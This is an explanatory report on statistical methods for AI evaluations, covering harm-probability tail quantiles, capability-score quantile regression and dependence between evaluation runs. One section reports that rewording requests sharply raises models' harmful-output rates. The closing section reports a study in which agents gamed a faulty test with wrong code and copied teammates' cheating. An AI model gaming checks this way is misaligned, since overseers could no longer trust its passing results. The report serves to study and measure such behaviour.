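An elicitation probability is continuous, but an evaluator usually estimates it from a limited number of samples, and sampling noise inflates the upper quantiles. Suppose every query has a true harm probability of 2%, so every quantile of the true probabilities is also 2%. If the evaluator samples 50 answers to each query, about 36% of queries will produce no harmful answers by chance, 37% will produce one, 19% two, and 8% three or more. The 0.95 quantile of the estimated rates is then three out of 50, or 6%, and the evaluator might wrongly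 conclude that some queries are three times as dangerous as the average.

With more queries, the estimate would only settle more closely on the wrong figure of 6%. Taking more samples per query reduces the error, because the standard deviation of an estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/k) for a true probability p and k independent samples. The following table also includes a case where the true probabilities average 2% and follow a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with parameters 1 and 49.

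| Samples per query | Estimated 0.95 quantile, every query at 2% | Estimated 0.95 quantile, probabilities vary |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| True value | 2.0% | 5.9% |

A *beta-binomial model* can separate the noise from real variation without so many samples. It assumes that each query's true probability comes from a beta distribution, and that the number of harmful answers then varies by chance around that probability. If the true probabilities have mean μ and variance s², the variance of the estimated rates is

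μ(1 − μ)/k + (1 − 1/k)s².

With μ = 2% and k = 50, chance alone would give the estimated rates a standard deviation of 1.98 percentage points. Their standard deviation in the table's second case is 2.77 points. Solving the formula for s, the standard deviation of the true probabilities, gives 1.96 points. This value and the mean determine the beta distribution, whose 0.95 quantile is 5.9%.

The evaluator has to take the 0.95 quantile from the fitted distribution rather than from estimates that the model has corrected for each query. The corrected estimates are pulled towards the average and vary less than the true probabilities, so in this example they would give 5.0%, which is too low. A beta distribution fitted mostly to safe queries may still misplace the tail if a few queries are far more dangerous than the rest, so the evaluator should compare the number of queries with high counts to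 the number that the model predicts.

The same noise affects daily or batch harm rates, especially if batches differ in size. Suppose the true rate is always 2%, and an evaluator grades 50 outputs on some days and 5,000 on others. Nearly every day with an estimated rate above 3% will be a 50-output day. A regression could then attribute a high tail quantile to whatever else differed on those days.

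Jones and colleagues avoided sampling in most of their experiments by computing the probability that the model assigns to one harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model and has no sampling noise. But it leaves out every other text that gives the same harmful information, so it may be a poor estimate of the probability of harm.

### Repeated sampling and rewording

Angell and colleagues tested four open models besides Llama-3.1-8B, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests without jailbreaks. They used the five-value judge and counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. In the table, "one greedy answer" means the model always picked the most likely next word.

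| Model | Queries with a harmful output, one greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful output, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one greedy answer but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report that Llama gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query.

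The last column gives, very roughly, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above about 1 in 14,000, not an average harm rate. A query with elicitation probability p produces at least one harmful output with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, which reaches one half when p is about 1 in 14,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the 0.82 quantile of the elicitation probability is therefore around 1 in 14,000.

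With so many samples, even rare judge errors matter. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a query that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The Olmo result suggests that false alarms were rarer than this for that model. Even if every flagged output were a false alarm, a uniform rate of about 2 in 100,000 across queries would be enough to produce the 17.9%. The rate could be higher for models whose safe answers are harder to grade, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may affect their estimates.

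Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, and even then, if ten of a query's answers are harmful, the 95% interval for its harm probability runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. *Importance sampling* needs fewer answers because it draws them from a second model that gives harmful ones more often. Each answer is weighted by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second model, so that the weighted average estimates the tested model's harm probability. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but they needed access to the models' internals.

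They also used the method to study how wording affects the probability of harm. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, without trying to make them more effective, and found that the probability could change by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. For 100 queries, they then sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated probability.

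| Model | Queries with a harmful output, original wording | Queries with a harmful output, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the danger, but sampling again from the chosen wording checks for this. The comparison still favours the rewordings, because the worst of 25 would usually be worse than the original even if the original were typical. It shows how widely the probability varies among wordings of the same request.

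An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a query before estimating a tail quantile. The quantile over all wordings describes the risk from a randomly worded request, if the rewordings resemble what users write. The quantile over requests, using only the worst wording of each, describes the risk from users who try several versions, and it depends on how many versions the evaluator tests. Under the first approach, the 25 rewordings of each request form a cluster.

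## What has quantile regression shown about high capability scores?

Ties are less of a problem for capability scores than for harm grades, because a model's benchmark accuracy is usually an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used several thousand such scores to estimate how high accuracy reaches for a given amount of training compute. Each evaluation run in its data is one model's attempt at one benchmark.

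Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They pre-train a base model on a large body of text, then adapt it in post-training, for example to follow instructions. Many groups can post-train an open base model, so it may have hundreds of descendants. The only covariate in the main analysis is the base model's pre-training compute, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). A common rule estimates this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). By that rule, pre-training a model with 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOPs.

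The data include about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,000 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They fitted a separate curve for each of six benchmarks:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The curve is an S-shaped sigmoid that rises from a floor of y₀ to a ceiling of y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 100% accuracy. Because β cannot be negative, the curve never falls as compute increases. The quantile level is τ = 0.98.

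The table gives the paper's estimates at 10^24 FLOPs, from all leaderboard periods together. The medians come from refitting the same curve to the released data at τ = 0.5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 0.98 quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | 53.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic subjects | 56.3% | 40.8% |
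| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | 20.6% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | 42.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | 31.5% |

The gap between the two columns is 33 points on MATH Level 5 but only 11 on GPQA. Post-training seems to explain part of this difference. Zhang and colleagues found that official base models were already close to the 0.98 curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

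They wrongly describe the 0.98 quantile curve as the performance that a developer can expect "with high probability". A new model drawn at random from the same population would have only a 2% chance of exceeding the curve. A developer would need 35 independent attempts to have a better-than-even chance of exceeding it at least once. A single attempt would reach the 0.02 quantile with 98% probability.

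### Why not use the maximum?

The highest score at each level of compute depends on how many models were trained there. If scores are Gaussian, the best of 10 models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is 2.7 above it. The true 0.98 quantile is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean in both cases. Later data can also test an estimate of this quantile, since 2% of new models from the same population should exceed it.

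Another reason is that a single unusual model can determine the maximum. One descendant of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best scores among descendants of the same base were 36% on BBH and 8% on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possibilities.

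A high quantile gives little protection against this in a small group. With fewer than 50 scores, the sample 0.98 quantile is the maximum, and Llama-3.2-1B had only 22 descendants on the leaderboard in the last quarter of 2024. The fitted curve is more robust than a separate estimate for each base model because its four parameters are also fitted to models with more or less compute.

High-quantile regression still seems rare in research on AI capabilities, where most work on top scores tracks record-holding models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also fits sigmoids to these six benchmarks, but includes only models that score at least as high as every model with a lower value of the input variable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the highest score achieved by each date. The research group Epoch AI tracks state-of-the-art models on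 its capability index, and reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Such trends show how quickly records improve, but they don't predict what share of new models will exceed a given level.

### How smoothing raises the curve

The kink in the check loss is awkward for algorithms that fit nonlinear curves by following slopes. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a smooth version,

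ℓ(u) = (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)u

where u is the score minus the curve, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, and κ = 50. As κ grows, this approaches the exact check loss. Its slope is w(u) + τ − 1, where

w(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κu)).

With the exact loss, w would be 1 for a model above the curve and 0 for a model below it. With the smooth loss, models near the curve count as partial exceedances:

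| Position of the model | Counts as |
|---|---|
| 10 points below the curve | 0.01 of an exceedance |
| 5 points below | 0.08 |
| 2 points below | 0.27 |
| On the curve | 0.50 |
| 2 points above | 0.73 |
| 5 points above | 0.92 |

If the curve were a flat line, the fit would place it where these weights average 2%. Near the top of a distribution, more models lie just below any given level than just above it. The weight added by models just below the line therefore exceeds the weight lost from models just above it, so the line has to move up to bring the average back to 2%.

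Smoothing gives the same result as taking the exact 0.98 quantile after adding logistic noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 points to every score. If scores at one level of compute are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smoothed quantile is 1.3 points too high, and 1.4% of models exceed it instead of 2%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 2.5 points too high and about 0.5% exceed it.

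The published curves show the same tendency. On average, 99.4% of the models in the released data lie on or below them. The shape of the sigmoid and a small penalty on its slope may also contribute to this. The smoothing also affects the estimates. Refitting with κ = 1,000, which makes the loss close to the exact one, changes one of the six values at 10^24 FLOPs by almost 4 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested values of κ from 20 to 1,000 on BBH and MATH Level 5. They found that loss and coverage on later models changed little once κ was moderate, and that a very large penalty did more harm. This supports their comparison between types of curve. But they measured predictive performance, not the height of the curve, so their analysis doesn't show whether the estimates in the first table are sensitive to κ.

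### The test on later models

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next, within the range of compute both periods covered. *Calibration error* is the average gap between 98% and the share of models on or below the curve, calculated within bins of similar compute.

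| Type of curve | Check loss on later models | Calibration error on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 0.00623 | 3.6% |
| Separate constant for each bin | 0.00500 | 2.8% |
| Flexible rising curve (I-spline) | 0.00492 | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00493 | 2.2% |

The calibration figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A useless curve fixed at 100% accuracy would have every model on or below it, so its calibration error would be exactly 2%, slightly better than the sigmoid's. Check loss penalises such a curve, and would be about 0.010 if scores averaged 50%, twice the sigmoid's. The sigmoid's check loss is 21% lower than the constant's, which is better evidence that compute helps to predict high scores.

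On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, coverage on later models stayed within 2 points of 98%. Because coverage can't exceed 100%, this shows only that at most about 4% of later models exceeded these curves, not that the share was close to 2%. In the released data the share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so the curves were stable but too high for a 0.98 quantile.

On MATH Level 5, by contrast, 7.0%, 3.2% and 5.1% of later models exceeded the earlier curve in the three successive tests. On IFEval, 8.7% exceeded it in the first test, but almost none did by the third. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to data that included their newer evaluations, using parameter count and release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 0.98 quantile rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The estimate of 53.9%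 for MATH Level 5 at 10^24 FLOPs pools periods with very different upper tails and is now out of date.

Better training or leaked test questions could explain the rise in mathematics scores. To look for leakage, Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released after the contest did not do significantly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. But all the models were newer than MATH-500, so this comparison can't rule out leakage of the older problems.

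The three tests are also better evidence about new descendants of familiar base models than about new base models. Judging by the counts in the paper's appendix, at least 57% of the listed models in the second period, and 59% in the third, had a base model that was already common in the period before. The additional evaluations are a harder test because they include new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The leaderboard curves generally remained above the best of these models, with MATH Level 5 again the main exception. This is reassuring for anyone who wants an upper bound, but if the curves were correct 0.98 quantiles, about 20 of every 1,000 models from the same population should have been above them.

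### Models that share a base

Each period has few exceedances. The counts below include only base models with at least ten descendants in that period, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

| Period | Models | Base models | Descendants of the most common base | Expected exceedances at τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2024 | 436 | 10 | 167 | 9 |
| July to September 2024 | 357 | 9 | 113 | 7 |
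| October to December 2024 | 786 | 18 | 156 | 16 |
| January to March 2025 | Over 1,100 | 17 | 197 | At least 22 |

Llama-3-8B is the most common base model in every period. All its descendants have the same compute value, so they show the height of the curve at one point but not its slope. They also share whatever made the base model better or worse than others with similar compute. Such differences exist, since Zhang and colleagues found that official base models often scored lower than ones trained with less compute.

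Models derived from the same base model also tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a combined score from two benchmarks. The typical correlation between two versions' scores was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects within one of the benchmarks. They calculated that picking the best of 27 related models can require the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

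These figures concern chance in which questions a benchmark contains and the choice of a single winner, so they don't show how strongly exceedances of the 0.98 quantile cluster by base model. For example, half of all base models might be strong for their compute and half weak, with 4% of each strong model's descendants exceeding the true quantile and none of the weak models' descendants doing so. The exceedance indicators of two descendants of the same base model would then have a correlation of only 0.02.

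In the first period, however, a randomly chosen model belongs to a group of 110 on average, which multiplies the variance of the number of exceedances by about 1 + 109 × 0.02, or 3.2. The 436 models are then equivalent to about 135 independent ones. The number of exceedances would still average 8.7, but its standard deviation would rise from 2.9 to 5.2.

Zhang and colleagues give no confidence band for the curve in the main text or appendices. They do calculate an approximate variance, but they use it to choose which models to evaluate on a limited budget. For each model, they work out how small changes in the four parameters would affect the curve at that model's compute, and turn the results into a matrix. They then add up the matrices and invert the total to approximate the variance of the parameters. They favour models that reduce the curve's average variance the most relative to their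 cost, which they assume is proportional to parameter count.

Adding the matrices in this way treats the models as independent. A second descendant of Llama-3-8B has the same matrix as the first, so ten descendants count ten times as much as one, however strongly their exceedances are correlated. The calculation also leaves out the density of scores near the curve, so it treats a model as equally informative where scores are sparse and where they are crowded. A separate term rewards spreading the chosen models across bins of compute, which limits the repetition but doesn't correct the variance.

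Zhang and colleagues report that this design produced curves close to the full-data curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with as little as 5% on GPQA and MUSR. Much of this reduction may be possible without the design. In the released data, curves from the chosen models differ from the full-data curves by an average of 2.2 points at the 20% budget, compared with 1.8 points for curves from randomly selected models.

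An evaluator could estimate a confidence band with a block bootstrap that draws base models with replacement, includes all the descendants of each one drawn, and refits the curve to each resample. With the ten base models of the first period, Llama-3-8B and its 167 descendants would be missing from about 35% of resamples. Resampling individual models instead would put roughly 167 Llama-3-8B descendants in every resample, so the band would leave out the uncertainty about which base models happen to exist. Ten base models are too few for a precise band, though, and resampling wouldn't reveal the upward shift from smoothing, because every refitted curve would have it too.

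Whether to resample base models depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. To forecast the scores of a new base model with a given amount of compute, the evaluator has to treat the existing base models as a sample and resample them. If the evaluator only wants to predict further descendants of the existing base models, the differences between those base models are fixed, so it makes more sense to resample descendants within each one.

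### Which models the curve describes

Zhang and colleagues caution that the curve describes only the observed models. If a rarely used training method gives better results with the same compute, the true boundary could be higher than their estimate. They add that selective reporting of models could also shift the estimate.

Suppose every developer trains five independent variants and publishes only the best. The 0.98 quantile of the published scores is then the 0.996 quantile of all the variants, because 0.996^5 is about 0.98. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a different leaderboard before one release and published the best. Related variants would produce a smaller shift than independent ones, but outsiders can seldom learn how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were.

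The relationship between compute and high scores also varies with the models and the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to frontier models, many of them closed, and found that high scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but not on MATH Level 5. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used older benchmarks, compute made little or no difference by the third period except on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

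## Are repeated evaluation runs independent?

Repeated evaluation runs are often not independent. Researchers have found dependence among answers given at the same time of day, turns of one conversation, repeated ratings by one automated judge, and agents that can read one another's work. These studies measured averages, correlations and yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't directly show how strongly exceedances of a high quantile are clustered. Most work on error bars for AI evaluations also concerns averages.

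### Error bars for an average score

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The average score on the test then estimates the average over the whole set. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, this equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers. For a model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points and the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately Gaussian.

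Questions that come in groups break the assumption of independence. For this case Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed. Its square is

SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where SE is the usual standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model finds some passages of text easier than others, its scores on one passage tend to fall on the same side of the average, so most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. In an extreme case, a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and the model gets all ten right on half of the passages and all ten wrong on the rest. The usual standard error is 1.6 points, while the clustered one is 5.0, the same as for 100 independent questions.

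Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column, calculated from Miller's ratios, gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
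|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP and RACE-H both test reading, but their corrections are very different, partly because DROP has more questions per passage. Scores on questions about the same passage are also more correlated in DROP. Assuming every passage in a benchmark has the same number of questions, the correlation between two questions on one passage is about 0.5 in DROP and 0.1 in RACE-H. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the correction from the scores. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do this directly from tables of question-level results.

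Correlation can also make an error bar smaller. Two models that answer the same questions tend to score low on the same ones, and subtracting their scores question by question removes this shared variation. In Miller's example, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between the two models is 0.5. By the formula, the variance of the difference falls by half, from 1/6 to 1/12, though Miller gives the reduction as a third.

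The shortcut works because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, a property quantiles don't have. If two models have the same 0.95 quantile but get their high scores on different questions, the 0.95 quantile of the differences can be far above zero.

### Small samples and rare failures

Even with independent questions, the usual confidence interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), can be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. They drew the model's true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and checked how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow.

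If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, its scores have no spread, so the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. Its prior gives equal weight to every success rate between 0 and 1. After S right answers and F wrong ones, the distribution of the rate is a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, an older non-Bayesian method, runs from 83.9% to 100%. Both performed well at every sample size in the simulations.

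The simulations favour the Bayesian method because they drew success rates from the uniform distribution it assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the method generally did at least as well as the usual interval.

The clustered standard error also fails with small samples. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues tested for grouped questions, only a beta-binomial model that used groups of questions in place of single queries had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

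Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval is safe. Rare failures show why no single number would work. If a system gives harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent runs contain none. The usual interval then runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate, so across repeated samples of 1,000 runs it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. After 1,000 runs without a harmful output, the Bayesian interval extends up to 0.37%.

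Tail quantiles have a similar problem, since only about five of 100 runs exceed the 0.95 quantile. Bowyer and colleagues simulated five settings, which cover success rates, comparisons between models and a combined measure of precision and recall, but not quantiles.

### What current guidance covers

Official guidance from 2026 also focuses on averages. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on evaluation statistics. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on similar questions in general.

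Which runs count as independent depends on whether the evaluator is estimating generalized accuracy or benchmark accuracy. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and ten answers to one question give as much information about generalized accuracy as 2.5 answers to separate questions. If an evaluator pools ten answers to every question, the usual standard error is therefore half as large as it should be for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it is 22% too large, because it includes variation between questions, which stays the same each time the test is repeated.

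NIST recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system together. The agency applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, though the method requires more assumptions. The summary covers average accuracy and doesn't mention quantiles.

A second NIST project deals more directly with tail risk. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidelines and invited comments. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed out that the draft already accepts that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", and asked NIST to apply this to its advice on statistical analysis. They argued that reports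 should give the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as the average, because a mean and a standard error can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators. The Network advises them to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials of each question, and choose statistics that suit their purpose, such as "worst-case statistics for risk assessment". It doesn't explain how to estimate such statistics, and it gives no advice on quantiles or on dependence between runs. The document's scope is narrow, though, and excludes attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results.

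### Answers at the same time of day

Evaluators usually assume that a fixed version of a model performs equally well whenever they query it. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this on one snapshot of GPT-4o. They gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from early August to the end of October 2025, with the same prompt and settings. The 6,930 answers, scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, had a mean score of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.26.

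Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged each batch of ten answers and searched the resulting series for cycles. They found six, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together, the cycles accounted for 20.3% of the series' variance and moved the expected score by 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. The series had no significant trend (p = 0.303).

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power when their servers are busy, for instance by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model. The experiment recorded only scores, so it can't confirm this. The cycles also don't fully match the explanation. A daily rhythm that changes over the week should produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours, but the analysis found cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the difference to limited resolution. They also used the same data to identify the cycles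 and measure their strength, which tends to exaggerate it.

The 20.3% figure applies to averages of ten answers, which contain much less random noise than single answers. If the answers within a batch are otherwise independent, the cycles account for about 2.5% of the variance of single answers. The amplitudes that Tschisgale and Wulff list imply about 1%.

Even a share this small matters if an evaluator collects all the answers at once, because the same shift affects all of them. A typical shift would be 0.03 to 0.04, while the usual standard error of the average of 1,000 answers is 0.008. The 1,000 answers would estimate the model's long-run average about as well as 40 to 90 answers collected at random times.

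Relative to the standard error, such shifts are smaller for a tail quantile than for the mean. If the whole distribution of a continuous score moved up and down in this way, the 0.95 quantile would move as much as the mean, by 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations of the score. But the quantile's standard error from 1,000 independent Gaussian scores is 0.067 standard deviations, about twice that of the mean.

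Spreading the runs at random over days and hours turns the shared shift into ordinary noise. An evaluator comparing two models can also query them at the same times, so that a shift common to both cancels. The experiment used one physics problem and one version of one model, so it does not show how large the cycles are for other systems.

### Turns of one conversation

Schessl measured how strongly successive turns of a conversation resemble each other. The data consist of 202 conversations, with 11,639 pairs of turns in total, between five German-speaking users and chatbots on four platforms. For each of 66 metrics, Schessl calculated the *lag-one correlation*, the correlation between the value at one point in a conversation and the value at the next. The averages for some of the families of metrics are:

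| Type of metric | Lag-one correlation | Effective sample size out of 11,639 |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 0.928 | 435 |
| Averages over the last 20 turns | 0.910 | 549 |
| Vocabulary and structure | 0.500 | 3,880 |
| Distance in meaning from a reference point | 0.450 | 4,415 |
| Size of the latest change in meaning | 0.057 | 10,394 |

The highest correlations result from how the metrics are calculated. Each running total includes the previous one, and successive 20-turn averages share 19 turns. An evaluator can avoid this part of the dependence by scoring each turn separately. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.50 are more informative about conversations themselves.

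Schessl then tested which metrics were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour. When all turns were treated as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant. Schessl applied two corrections, one based on effective sample size and one on a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations. Only 47 associations remained significant after both (34 of the 81, or 42%, did not). The corrections seem to have removed weaker findings, since 57% of the 47 associations replicated in held-out conversations, compared with 30% of the other 34.

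A real but weak association can also lose its significance, so the 42% doesn't estimate how many associations were false. The first correction may also be too severe. In one of Schessl's examples, a metric with a lag-one correlation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a label over 200 pairs of turns. The p-value is 0.034 when the turns are treated as independent, but 0.51 once the formula reduces the 200 pairs to 22 effective observations.

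That formula is for an average. The precision of a correlation depends on how persistent both series are, and for two unrelated AR(1) series the product of their lag-one correlations replaces φ. If the label's lag-one correlation were 0.5, the product would be 0.4. The effective sample size would then be 86 and the p-value 0.17, still not significant but much less extreme.

The analysis could also make the correction too weak, because it resamples conversations as if they were independent, although only five people took part and each presumably has recurring habits. Schessl also reports failure rates of 14% for metrics with little memory and 33% for the others. No weighted average of these rates can reach 42%, so they and the 42% figure can't all come from the same set of 81 associations.

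The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, especially since it comes from one author's corpus and one set of labels. The correlations between turns are a simpler measurement, and researchers often ignore them. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers that analyse conversations with language models turn by turn, and 26 made no correction for dependence over time.

### Repeated ratings of one output

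An evaluator may ask an automated judge to rate each output several times, hoping that random errors will cancel. Zhang and Martinez of Google tested whether they do in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 judgments. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, and the researchers compared the ratings with human labels.

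On the 150 answers from the easier of two datasets, about half of which were correct, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across both datasets, a standard error that treated the ten ratings as independent was typically about 2.7 times too small. Larger judges did not consistently have lower correlations. With the standard prompt, the correlation was 0.72 for the 32-billion-parameter model and highest, at 0.89, for the smallest model.

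The judge starts afresh each time, so these ratings don't influence one another. They are alike because some answers are harder to judge than others. If a judge has a 95% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, ten ratings will measure that tendency quite accurately, but they won't show that the answer is wrong. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlations separately for correct and incorrect answers, so the correlations reflect how the judge's error rate varied from answer to answer, rather than just the difference between right and wrong answers.

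Averaging repeated ratings therefore does little to refine a coarse harm score, because with correlations this high, most outputs get nearly all yes or nearly all no ratings. A harmless output that the judge consistently rates as severe will also stay in the upper tail of scores, however often the judge rates it.

Human labels helped more than extra ratings could. Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct label for 10% of the answers and estimated the share of correct answers in the whole set. Where the judge was at least somewhat better than chance, the average error of this estimate fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose the labelled answers to have about the same proportion of correct answers as the whole set, which makes the gain look larger than it would with a random sample. The labels did not make the judge better at telling which individual answers were correct.

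Allowing for the correlation also improved the 95% intervals for the judge's rate of wrongly accepting answers. Under a standard statistical model that assumed independent ratings, none of the 42 intervals, one for each combination of judge, prompt and dataset, contained the rate calculated from human labels. Under a beta-binomial version, which allows for the correlation, the intervals contained that rate in 19 of 21 cases on the easier dataset and 12 of 21 on the harder one.

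All the answers came from one family of benchmarks, in which a reference solution usually exists. The correlations could be higher or lower for judges of harmful content, which have to apply vaguer criteria, and for larger commercial models.

### Agents that see one another's work

AI agents that work together can change each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between them. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

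In most experiments the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

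Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, again with gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat every time, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

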